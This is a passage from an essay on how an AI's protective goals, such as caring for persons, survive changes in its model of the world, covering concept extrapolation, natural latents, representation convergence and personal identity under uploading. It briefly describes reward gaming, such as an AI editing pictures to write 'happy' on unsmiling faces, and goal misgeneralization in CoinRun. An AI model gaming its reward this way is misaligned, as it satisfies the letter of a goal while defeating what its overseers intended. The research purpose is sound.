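Sometimes a value is tied to a theory. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral doctrine around the fluid. If scientists then found that caloric doesn't exist, it would seem better to return to the feeling about warmth that came before the doctrine and attach it to particle motion than to take the doctrine literally and value whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity.

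Arbital applies this to someone who believes that goodness is whatever God commands and then loses her faith. She can despair, look for the closest thing to a God and obey that, or return to her moral feelings from before she adopted the theory and apply them to the world as she now sees it. All three responses are consistent. Arbital predicts that a confused person would find the last most appealing, because her theory depended on a factual belief she now rejects, and she would have to change it greatly to keep it.

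Other theories carry over more easily. In an Arbital example, Alice believes in private property and holds that it should change hands only by consent. She then worries because property is made of atoms, and her body exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with the public atmosphere. She can say that people own atoms, make an exception for those exchanged in breathing, and keep the rest of her theory. She doesn't need to abandon ownership or rebuild it from her feelings about effort and reward. Her theory drew on true things her parents told her about the economies of East and West Germany, and it never depended on a false picture of physics.

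It is hard to say whether equal protection for all persons resembles caloric or Alice's property. Arbital notes that the Christian belief that God created all souls equal seems to have helped cause opposition to slavery. An agent that discarded every moral theory with a false belief in its history might lose the principle that everyone counts equally, and be left with feelings that mostly favour family and friends. Arbital gives this as a reason to keep explicit moral theories where possible, but also argues that most such theories today are incoherent, evil or both. One suggestion is to have a single person look at the results of each policy and report which one is horrifying. The objection is that an ancient Greek in that role might have recoiled from a future in which people cared so little for glorious death in battle.

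### Rebinding as a moral decision

A diamond maximizer that has learned about neutrons can easily rebind its concept of carbon to ordinary carbon-12 atoms. Carbon-14 is harder, even though the agent knows everything relevant about it, including that half of it decays into nitrogen in under six thousand years. Whether the decay matters depends on whether the goal was to have diamond now or to have diamond that lasts, and the original definition did not distinguish the two.

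Chimpanzees pose the same problem for "person". Suppose biologists have established that a chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human, can plan and feel empathy, and has no recursive language. An agent that now defines persons by brain regions and mental abilities must decide how much cortex is enough and whether language is necessary. The thresholds it picks will also apply to newborns and people with brain injuries. People who argue about how to treat chimpanzees recognise these decisions as ethical, though the agent may regard them as a technical update to its definitions.

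The difficulty can also arise with ordinary minds. McCluskey's *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a hypothetical AI whose programmer thought in Newtonian terms and believed that only persons who exist now matter morally. The programmer dies, and nobody else can correct the AI. Later, people from Earth settle other galaxies, and the AI models the universe with relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening "now".

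For slow-moving observers, the disagreement is roughly *vd/c²*, where *v* is the difference in their speeds along the line to the distant place, *d* is its distance and *c* is the speed of light. A point on the equator moves at about 0.46 kilometres per second as the Earth turns. This motion can shift "now" in a galaxy 2.5 million light years away by nearly four years in each direction every day, so whether a child there matters could change between morning and evening.

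McCluskey considers several translations:

| "Exists now" becomes | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exists now by the AI's own motion | Two instances of the same AI can disagree by centuries about who counts |
| Exists now by some standard frame of reference | The choice of frame looks arbitrary |
| Was born where the AI could in principle have seen it by now | Being observable was probably not why the programmer cared about present people |
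| Was born anywhere except where the AI could still have an influence | The AI must care about possibly vast numbers of distant descendants |

The AI might also drop the restriction to present people, either because it finds a better theory or because it guesses that the programmer would have dropped it. The first row is closest to what the programmer wrote, and the other rows depend on why he wrote it. *Ontological Crises* does not clearly favor any of these options.

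Wei Dai doubts that any principled translation exists. That doubt applies well here, and it matters because many people dislike moral arbitrariness. A commenter replied that the problem is the opposite, and that too many translations qualify because there are so few requirements. Both claims can be true, since there could be dozens of ways to carry "person" into a new ontology, all correct about everyone now alive, with no good reason to prefer any of them. Dai adds that nihilism deserves a fairer hearing than it usually gets. But an agent that responded by protecting nobody would also be choosing arbitrarily, and its choice would be much worse for the people concerned.

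### Asking someone

An agent could rebind the easy cases itself and ask its programmers about the rest. For example, it would define carbon as carbon-12 and ask them about carbon-14. This is better than deciding silently because humans can see the moral decision and make it themselves.

The proposal leads to a regress because the agent must know who its programmers are, and that definition also belongs to the old ontology. If the agent understood programmers as things made of carbon atoms and now finds only quantum fields, it must rebind "programmer" before it can ask how to rebind anything else. Designers could stop the regress by defining the word by something simple, such as possession of a secret key, but then the agent would take moral instruction from anyone who stole the key.

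The regress is more direct for "person", because programmers are persons. Suppose the programmer has had herself uploaded, two copies are running, and they disagree about whether uploads count as persons. The agent would have to know which copy is the programmer to learn what a person is. It could have asked her before the ontological shift, when she was still easy to identify, but neither she nor the agent then had the concepts to describe the cases that would matter.

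A related view is that nobody should impose a translation from outside, because people have preferences about how to handle a change of ontology. People already cope with finding that things they cared about, such as ghosts, are not real. An AI could learn how they think, on reflection, one should cope, which may differ from how they actually do. The argument also applies to the AI's beliefs, because its user has a stake in which beliefs it acts on. If an AI believes that the Moon is made of blue cheese and its user does not trust that belief, the AI could have her preferences exactly right and still make plans she would reject.

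Critics of this view reply that a general method for matching one model with another could still handle most cases and return an error when no match exists, though they accept that there is no obviously correct way to resolve the errors. For "person", the appeal to reflection also requires deciding whose reflection counts. An upload's opinion can help settle whether uploads are persons only if somebody has already decided to count it.

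### Valuing events instead of worlds

Much of the problem rests on the common assumption that a utility function scores "worlds", or complete physical configurations of the universe. The alignment researcher Abram Demski questions this assumption in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. Under this assumption, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about people, the function must contain a detector that finds people among the quarks, and new physics would require a new detector.

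Demski prefers a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values to *events*, such as "Ana is at home". Complete worlds need not exist in the theory at all. An event about a person has the same standing as an event about a quark, since the agent infers both from experience. Its values must satisfy an averaging rule. If events A and B cannot both happen, then

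U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where P is probability and U is value.

This would let an agent learn physics and keep "person" as one of its own terms without first finding persons among the fields. It does not settle how to value new cases. Suppose the agent gives "Ana survives the night" a value of 1, then learns that she might survive as an organism, with probability 0.9, or only as an upload, with probability 0.1. The rule requires 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 1, where *a* and *b* are the values of the two kinds of survival. As with heat, coherence permits more than one answer. The agent can set both values to 1, or it can set *a* to about 1.11 and *b* to 0, which makes the upload worthless.

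The framework also suits goals with no end date. In Demski's example, an agent gains 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a full history of the world, because after any finite stretch without a press, the agent might still press the button later. "Nobody ever deletes Ana" has the same structure. An agent that assigns values to events needs only a probability that someone will ever delete Ana, which it revises as time passes.

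Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed the essay. She agrees that the ontology problem is real, but thinks the framework only hints at a solution until someone specifies the language in which the agent states its events and how it updates the values of those events. She also points out that the probability of an eventual button press can be impossible to compute. Kosoy would keep the utility function and define it over everyday things, with physics providing a more detailed account of how those things behave. Caring about people then means having a model of what a person is, with many adjustable settings and perhaps an unclear boundary. Demski doubts that one such model could capture how people switch between ontologies when they make value judgements, and thinks the philosophical work of reconciling those ontologies may never be finished. On Kosoy's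 approach, Ana's copies are persons if they fall within the model's settings, so the dispute would be about who chose the settings and from which examples.

### Model splintering and its tests

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, studies each transition between imperfect models instead of searching for a definition that works in every possible universe. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) explains that nearly every human concept refers to a bundle of features that usually occur together. *Model splintering* occurs when those features stop occurring together and the label no longer fits. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. The paper gives the example of a police AI that learned the old definition of death as a stopped heart and so arrests transplant surgeons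 for multiple killings.

A sorting robot that earns a point for every red, smooth cube illustrates Armstrong's formal version. Every other object it has encountered is a blue, furry egg. The robot could count red things, count smooth things, or give 0.3 points for redness and 0.7 for smoothness, and its totals would be the same. Under these three rules, a red, furry egg would score 1, 0 and 0.3 respectively. A reward function splinters when several versions of it give the same rewards for everything in the old model but different rewards for things that can occur in the new one. The three candidate meanings of "person" that all fit Ana before her first operation are versions of this kind.

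An agent can also cause the splintering. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong describes an AI that is rewarded for pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them. Once it can edit the text, it can write "happy" on pictures of unsmiling faces. Similarly, a system that is tasked with keeping people alive and can create uploads could produce many things that meet one part of the concept of a living person but not the others.

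Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) turns the picture example into a test. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling ones "SAD". A second, unlabelled set includes some mismatches. The algorithm must learn two classifiers, one for faces and one for text, and can then ask a human once which one was wanted. Largely random behaviour can score 0.75. The company's method scored 0.925 when only 10 per cent of the unlabelled images were mismatched, and averaged 0.903 over mismatch rates from zero to 30 per cent.

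The next test used an acting agent in the video game CoinRun, where a character runs through a level to reach a coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them without reward information on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The team's algorithm, ACE, used unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels to produce two hypotheses about the goal: reach the coin, or reach the right-hand end.

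| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a human chose between two pictures | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat blind running, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. ACE went back for the coin, which is a real improvement, but even its best version missed more than a quarter of the coins. The evidence covers only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily examine how it works.

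Both tests also have features that "person" lacks. Their designers knew the two candidate goals, though a commenter on the image benchmark pointed out that other splits might need more than two classifiers. The human who chose between the pictures knew what the game was for. Armstrong separates preferences people hold but have not stated in enough detail from preferences that are not yet defined, and says that asking for feedback is not enough for the second kind. A supervisor shown pictures of Ana's body and her upload may have no answer.

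The agent that pursued both hypotheses needed no answer, and its approach may transfer better. It would protect both the body and the upload while the meaning of "person" remained unsettled. The approach worked in CoinRun because an agent can usually collect the coin and still reach the right-hand end. It would work at Ana's third stage if there were enough electricity and hospital care for everyone. At her fourth stage, cutting the link may free one person or kill another, and an agent that gives both readings equal weight cannot satisfy both.

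## Whether a more capable mind would share the human concept of a person

Every method for rebinding a goal needs something in the new ontology for the goal to refer to. If a more capable mind already has something very like the human concept of a person, translating a protective rule mostly means finding that concept; otherwise, somebody has to build a substitute. A mathematical theory describes when a concept in one mind must also be available in another, and researchers have measured how much trained neural networks have in common.

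### Valuing things that nobody observes

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a mind's model that the mind infers from observations rather than observing directly. Eyes receive patterns of light, and the brain infers a tree. Other people's happiness is latent too, since a smile might be a grimace. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that most of what people value is latent in this way. People want even strangers they will never hear of to be happy, and they want this to be true, not just to believe it.

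"Happy" and "stranger" are concepts in a human model of the world. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy would not be satisfied by false reports that they are, but because ghosts do not exist, an AI cannot give her what she wants. The pointers problem is to work out what the latent variables in a person's model correspond to, in the world or in another mind's model, and what "correspond" means.

An AI that adopts a person's own model of the world will repeat her mistakes and predict badly, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what she values. Asking her to rank outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows her pictures from several possible worlds, and a genocide is under way in some of them. She marks down only the worlds where the pictures show mass graves, so the AI infers that she prefers hidden killings to visible ones. Observing her behaviour doesn't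 solve the problem either, because her choices reveal nothing about how much she values people whom those choices never affect.

A more capable mind is more likely to have the concept of a tree than that of a ghost. Trees grow all over the Earth, and examining one gives information about the others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. Human beings are also alike enough that a doctor who has treated one patient knows a great deal about the next. This similarity is a good reason to expect a capable mind to have a concept of the human organism, but a weaker reason to expect it to share the human concept of a person, which people also use to decide who is still the same individual and whose choices count.

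An observer who overlooks a difference in concepts can badly misjudge what someone wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane because she doesn't know what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes she knows might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

They tested this with simulated walkers on a grid with two goals and several solid-looking blocks. Some blocks had a notch, a lighter square that a walker could pass through. Walkers who didn't understand notches went around every block, and if blocks enclosed their favourite goal, they went to the other one. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a standard algorithm for inferring goals from behaviour, assumes that the walker knows the true map. In the hardest case, the walker could reach her favourite goal in only one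 of three grids, and the algorithm inferred with high confidence that she preferred the other goal. An algorithm that estimated her goals and her understanding of the map together got the right answer. The 100 people who watched the same routes gave answers much closer to those of this joint algorithm.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the difference:

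loss ≤ γR/(1−γ)² × D

Here R is the largest reward, D is the largest difference between what the two maps predict for any single step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. When γ is 0.9, the multiplier γ/(1−γ)² is 90. When γ is 0.99, it is 9,900, so the same misunderstanding can lose the agent about a hundred times as much reward.

The experimenters gave the joint algorithm both the true map and the walker's version, which only left out the notches. That advantage may be missing for "person", because a human concept need not be a simplified version of anything in a more capable mind's model.

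### When a concept is sure to carry over

De Blanc searched for the best available map between two particular models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concept translates into another agent's concepts without knowing what those concepts are. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them, but may use completely different latent variables to do so. The theory depends on two conditions.

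*Mediation* means that the latent, Λ, explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Rolls of a die with an unknown bias are related, because each roll is evidence about the bias and so about the next roll. Once someone knows the bias, one roll gives no further information about another. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent. In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches because any one patch shows it. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty).

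A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container is an approximate example. A thermometer in any part of the gas gives the same reading, and well-separated parts have almost nothing else in common.

The main theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that Alice's is redundant. The argument is short:

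1. Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree.
2. Hold Bob's latent at some fixed value. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so the two results are independent as well.
3. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary.
4. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, so anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers.

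If Alice's concept is a natural latent, she can be sure that it is recoverable from Bob's model, as long as his latents explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose that Alice's latent mediates and that she wants this guarantee for every possible Bob. One Bob might simply use X₁ itself as his latent, which counts as a mediator. To be recoverable from that, her latent must follow from X₁ alone. Another might use X₂, so her latent must also follow from X₂ alone. A concept without this redundancy may still carry over to a particular mind, but Alice can't be sure of it in advance.

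Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately. In a worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is close to fair, the two batches nearly always have the same majority. Someone who knows the second batch still has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The uncertainty is small because the majority is in real doubt only for biases within about 0.03 of one half, or about 6 per cent of the range.

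The theorem tolerates errors like this one. The uncertainty that remains about the redundant quantity, given the mediator, is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so ε_med is zero and the limit is about 0.12 bits. Any mind that knows the coin's bias therefore knows Carol's majority almost perfectly. The limit falls to 0.058 bits if the two redundancy errors are counted separately, because the first batch settles its own majority exactly.

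### Minds that predict differently

The proof assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, which is doubtful when one of them predicts much better than the other. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an essay from the same line of research, gives an example in which similar predictions lead to different concepts.

A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and the output copies the input, so its natural latent is the whole message. Another is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. For this agent, the input and output have nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Each agent gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly one in a quadrillion.

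The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is as much evidence as 50 heads in a row provide that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. Their latents differ by a million bits, though each meets the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. With other numbers, the gap between the latents can be exponentially larger than the gap between the predictions.

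Readers of the essay questioned whether this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so a little evidence should be able to change concepts a lot. The same reader suspected that the divergence is the wrong measure here because the two agents, unlike two systems trained on similar data, expect such different worlds. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep "working" and "broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latents.

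The essay also offers a partial repair, which is to build the latent by drawing a fresh random value for each observation, given all the others. In the channel example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what any value of the latent implies about the message. A similar limit on disagreement holds in general, though it loosens as the number of variables grows.

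The reply about neuroscientists seems right about how science works, but it offers little reassurance to anyone relying on a protection. A more capable mind has probably learned many compact, decisive facts that people have not, and some of them could be about what persons are.

### Ana's face and Ana's memories

To illustrate the conditions with an example that is not part of Wentworth and Lorell's theory, suppose that Ana lives in a town of 1,024 people, so that it takes 10 bits to specify which of them someone has met. Her face, voice, memories and fingerprints each supply all 10 bits. Identical twins and people with amnesia are rare exceptions, so "which person this is" is very nearly redundant across these signs. However strange its other concepts are, a mind that can explain why this face always comes with those memories must contain information from which one could work out that she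 is Ana.

Now the clinic opens, and uploads start going about town in robot bodies that all look the same. If one meeting in ten is with a robot, the face leaves 10 bits of uncertainty about who it is in those meetings, or one bit averaged over all meetings. Other minds' latents could then leave up to one bit of uncertainty about who was met, where before they left almost none.

Copying causes a different problem, because nobody can calculate how redundant the concept of a person is without first deciding how to count copies. When three copies of Ana are running, her memories leave about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about who is speaking if the copies count as three individuals, but none if they count as one person in three places.

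Before the clinic opened, "this body" and "this stream of memories" always picked out the same individual. Afterwards, neither can be recovered from the face and the memories separately, so the guarantee no longer holds for either concept across those two signs. A capable mind would probably still have both concepts, because faces and fingerprints both identify the body, and an upload's conversations on Monday and Tuesday both identify the stream of memories. But it would have no reason from the theory to treat either one as the successor to "person".

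A mind's model could include cases where the two concepts differ before any such case occurs in the town. Someone who has never heard of uploading resembles the agent who trusts the channel, because she expects every face to come with the matching memories. A mind that expects uploads to become common resembles the agent who thinks the channel is broken. The two could agree about everyone they have met so far and still divide people up differently.

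Redundancy also does not help with qualities that leave no reliable trace. If nothing the upload says or does shows whether it has feelings, "a being with feelings" does not follow from the observations, and the theorem does not guarantee that another mind will have that concept.

Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the concept can be recovered. For example, a full record of the molecules in a gas determines its temperature, whether or not anyone calculates it. Wentworth and Lorell give some informal reasons to expect minds to represent natural latents explicitly. A natural latent is the smallest quantity sufficient for the explanation, so it suits a system with limited capacity, and it is still available when one source of information fails. But a mind can represent a concept and give it no weight. A burglar, for example, needs an accurate idea of who owns what but steals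 anyway.

### Whether neural networks come to resemble one another

Neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can look inside them. A network encodes each input, such as a picture or a sentence, as a long list of numbers called a *representation*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one learns from images and another from text. It suggests that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts.

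The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, the researchers listed the 10 images that a vision model placed nearest to it and the 10 captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The average overlap between the two lists is the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01, and identical ones would score 1. Stronger language models had higher scores with vision models.

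Several groups re-examined this result in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that size alone can make networks look alike. Wider networks have longer lists of numbers, which raises the similarity that some measures find by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, which gives researchers who report only the best-matching pair more chances to find a good match. The team shuffled the pairing of images and captions to see what scores chance would produce, then counted only the excess. After this correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole arrangement of the data, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things.

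Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that even this agreement goes very deep. In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two networks can pick the same ones because there are no closer matches. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between vision and language models held steady only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the collection.

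Their explanation is that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each differently. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail does not explain the whole gap. They also tested 55 language models and found that newer ones no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

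*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) traces part of that last result to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its similarity to a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.26 for short machine-written captions. The correlation for the detailed captions was still 0.59 after a program cut them to a tenth of their length. But the similarity between the best vision and language models, at a little over 0.3, remained well below the 0.5 or so for two models of the same kind.

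In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies seem to conflict because they apply tests of different strength. Full convergence would mean agreement about every distance, while the original evidence concerned only lists of neighbours. They also found that correcting for chance across many layers can hide a trend. In one family of models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, but the upward trend remained when they compared fixed layers. They attribute at least part of the collapse in the 15-million-image test to the fixed number of neighbours, which makes the test stricter as the collection grows. Convergence on the whole arrangement therefore remains an open question.

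Work on language models alone is probably more relevant to a written rule. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models using one measure for both broad and fine agreement. The average correlation between two models was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 among the closest sentences, with neighbourhoods of half a per cent of the collection. This is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who asked whether agreement grows as models improve, because agreement can grow while remaining low.

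Some fine distinctions survived. Within groups of sentences with the same meaning, the correlation was 0.50, about the same as across unrelated sentences. Agreement also fell most sharply when the researchers changed the logical scope of a sentence, for example from "no patient agreed" to "not every patient agreed". This is mildly encouraging for protective rules, which often depend on such differences.

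The closest evidence about agents that plan comes from networks that predict how a scene will change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that such networks become more alike when they learn the same environment, though their architecture limits how alike they become.

The measurements are fairly good evidence that the networks share broad human categories, but much weaker evidence that they share fine distinctions. All of the measurements are limited as evidence about unfamiliar minds, because the networks may share human categories as a result of learning them from humans, who wrote the text, took most of the photographs and chose what to put on the internet.

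### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, avoids this weakness because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's representations. This is better evidence for convergence than any comparison of language models, although the program and human players share the same board, rules and goal.

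Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a simple direction that separated the two. They then applied two filters:

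- **Teachability.** A weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve on new positions after training on examples of the concept. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The concept had to be easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

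| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the four players got 13 out of 52 right before the training and 24 out of 51 after it. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Four people is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may partly have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general.

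In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. In the line that followed, it gave up its queen, conventionally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. Without the provoked pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Human players knew each element of the plan, but they would not have combined them this way and would have put more weight on keeping the queen.

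A more capable mind might similarly have the human concept of a person, use it in most situations, and depart from it where another concept served its goals better. The grandmasters' results suggest that people could learn at least some of those other concepts. But people can't check a new concept of a person against a result that everyone accepts, as the grandmasters could check AlphaZero's ideas by whether they won the game.

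### Borderline cases

A similarity score is an average over ordinary examples, so it would barely change if two networks disagreed about uploads. If they agreed on everything in a collection of 1,024 items except one description of an upload, which they placed in completely different neighbourhoods, the nearest-neighbour score would typically fall by about 0.003 at most. Adding more descriptions of uploads would help, but the score would still show only which descriptions each network groups together. Two networks could both place "the clinic deleted Ana's upload" close to "the hospital switched off Ana's ventilator", yet one might classify the deletion as a killing and the other as maintenance.

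*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that similar representations need not have any settled meaning. It draws on a problem due to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when an animal sees a dog, but sometimes also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might mean "dog", in which case the animal is sometimes mistaken, or "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case it never is. A list of what causes the state doesn't determine which meaning it has.

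If a network's internal state responds to every living person, we still can't tell which meaning of "person" it represents, because several meanings fit everyone now alive. A second network with an identical state would be just as ambiguous, so a perfect similarity score between the two would not show which meaning is right.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who ties a representation's meaning to its function. For a protective rule, an engineer could check whether the part of the system that applies the rule responds to an upload. That would show how the system behaves now, but the rule's writers may not have specified a right answer to compare it with.

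Another approach is to give a language model the questions from the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers about whether a person survives teletransportation or uploading. The model may have read both the survey and the arguments behind it, so agreement with the majority of philosophers might show only that it had learned their usual answers. A more informative test would vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the cost of the electricity needed to run an upload, and then check whether the model's answer stays the same when it is acting as an agent with control of the upload's server.

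## Whether an uploaded, copied or merged person is the same person

Ana survives what the clinic does to her only if someone who exists afterwards is Ana, not just someone exactly like her. In *The unimportance of identity*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference with two white billiard balls. They can be exactly similar, or *qualitatively identical*, but they aren't *numerically identical*, because they are two balls rather than one.

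Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes three doubts about uploads. The first is that a computer might be unable to think or feel, and the second is that a scan might miss something important in the brain. The third, which theories of personal identity address, is that even if computers can be conscious and the scan is perfect, the upload might be only a very good copy of someone who has died.

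### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has uploaded a person, or even a fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses *emulation* only for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. A *simulation* only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on Ana's diary could imitate her style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about.

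Mapping a brain down to its synapses currently destroys it. Technicians fix the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. A map shows which cells connect but not how they behave, and no one has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

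Most of the recent progress has been with flies. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories, so experience cannot affect it later as it would a real fly. A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system followed in September, and hobbyists soon had "fly brains" playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code for some of these demonstrations and found that most had no working loop from sensation to movement. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay, so modellers have to guess or fit those values.

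The version of Ana's third stage in which the scan destroys her brain is therefore much closer to existing methods than the version in which she goes home.

### Bodies, minds and further facts

Parfit imagines a Teletransporter in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. The record travels by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exact replica from new matter. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and someone else wakes up with his memories.

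The second group may hold a bodily view of identity. *Animalism*, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, is the claim that each of us is a human animal. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, summarise it as the view that we exist for as long as our self-maintaining biological systems do. One argument for it is that the animal in Ana's chair has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If Ana is not that animal, two things in the chair are thinking her thoughts. Parfit (2008), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, replies that a person can differ from her organism as a statue differs from the lump of matter that composes it, since the two have different histories.

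The psychological view goes back to John Locke. It ties identity to *psychological continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at one time with someone later. The overlap matters because memories fade. At seventy Ana may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered more of her early life.

Versions of this view differ on what must cause the continuity. If it must be the normal cause, the continued existence of the same brain, the upload isn't Ana, however much it remembers. If any reliable cause is enough, a good scanner is as acceptable as a brain. So someone can firmly hold the psychological continuity view and still refuse to be uploaded.

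Parfit calls both views *Reductionist* because they say that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts about bodies and minds. On these views, once we know those facts, there is nothing left to find out about whether someone is the same person. A *Non-Reductionist* thinks identity involves something more, perhaps a soul or a further fact that doesn't depend on any separate thing.

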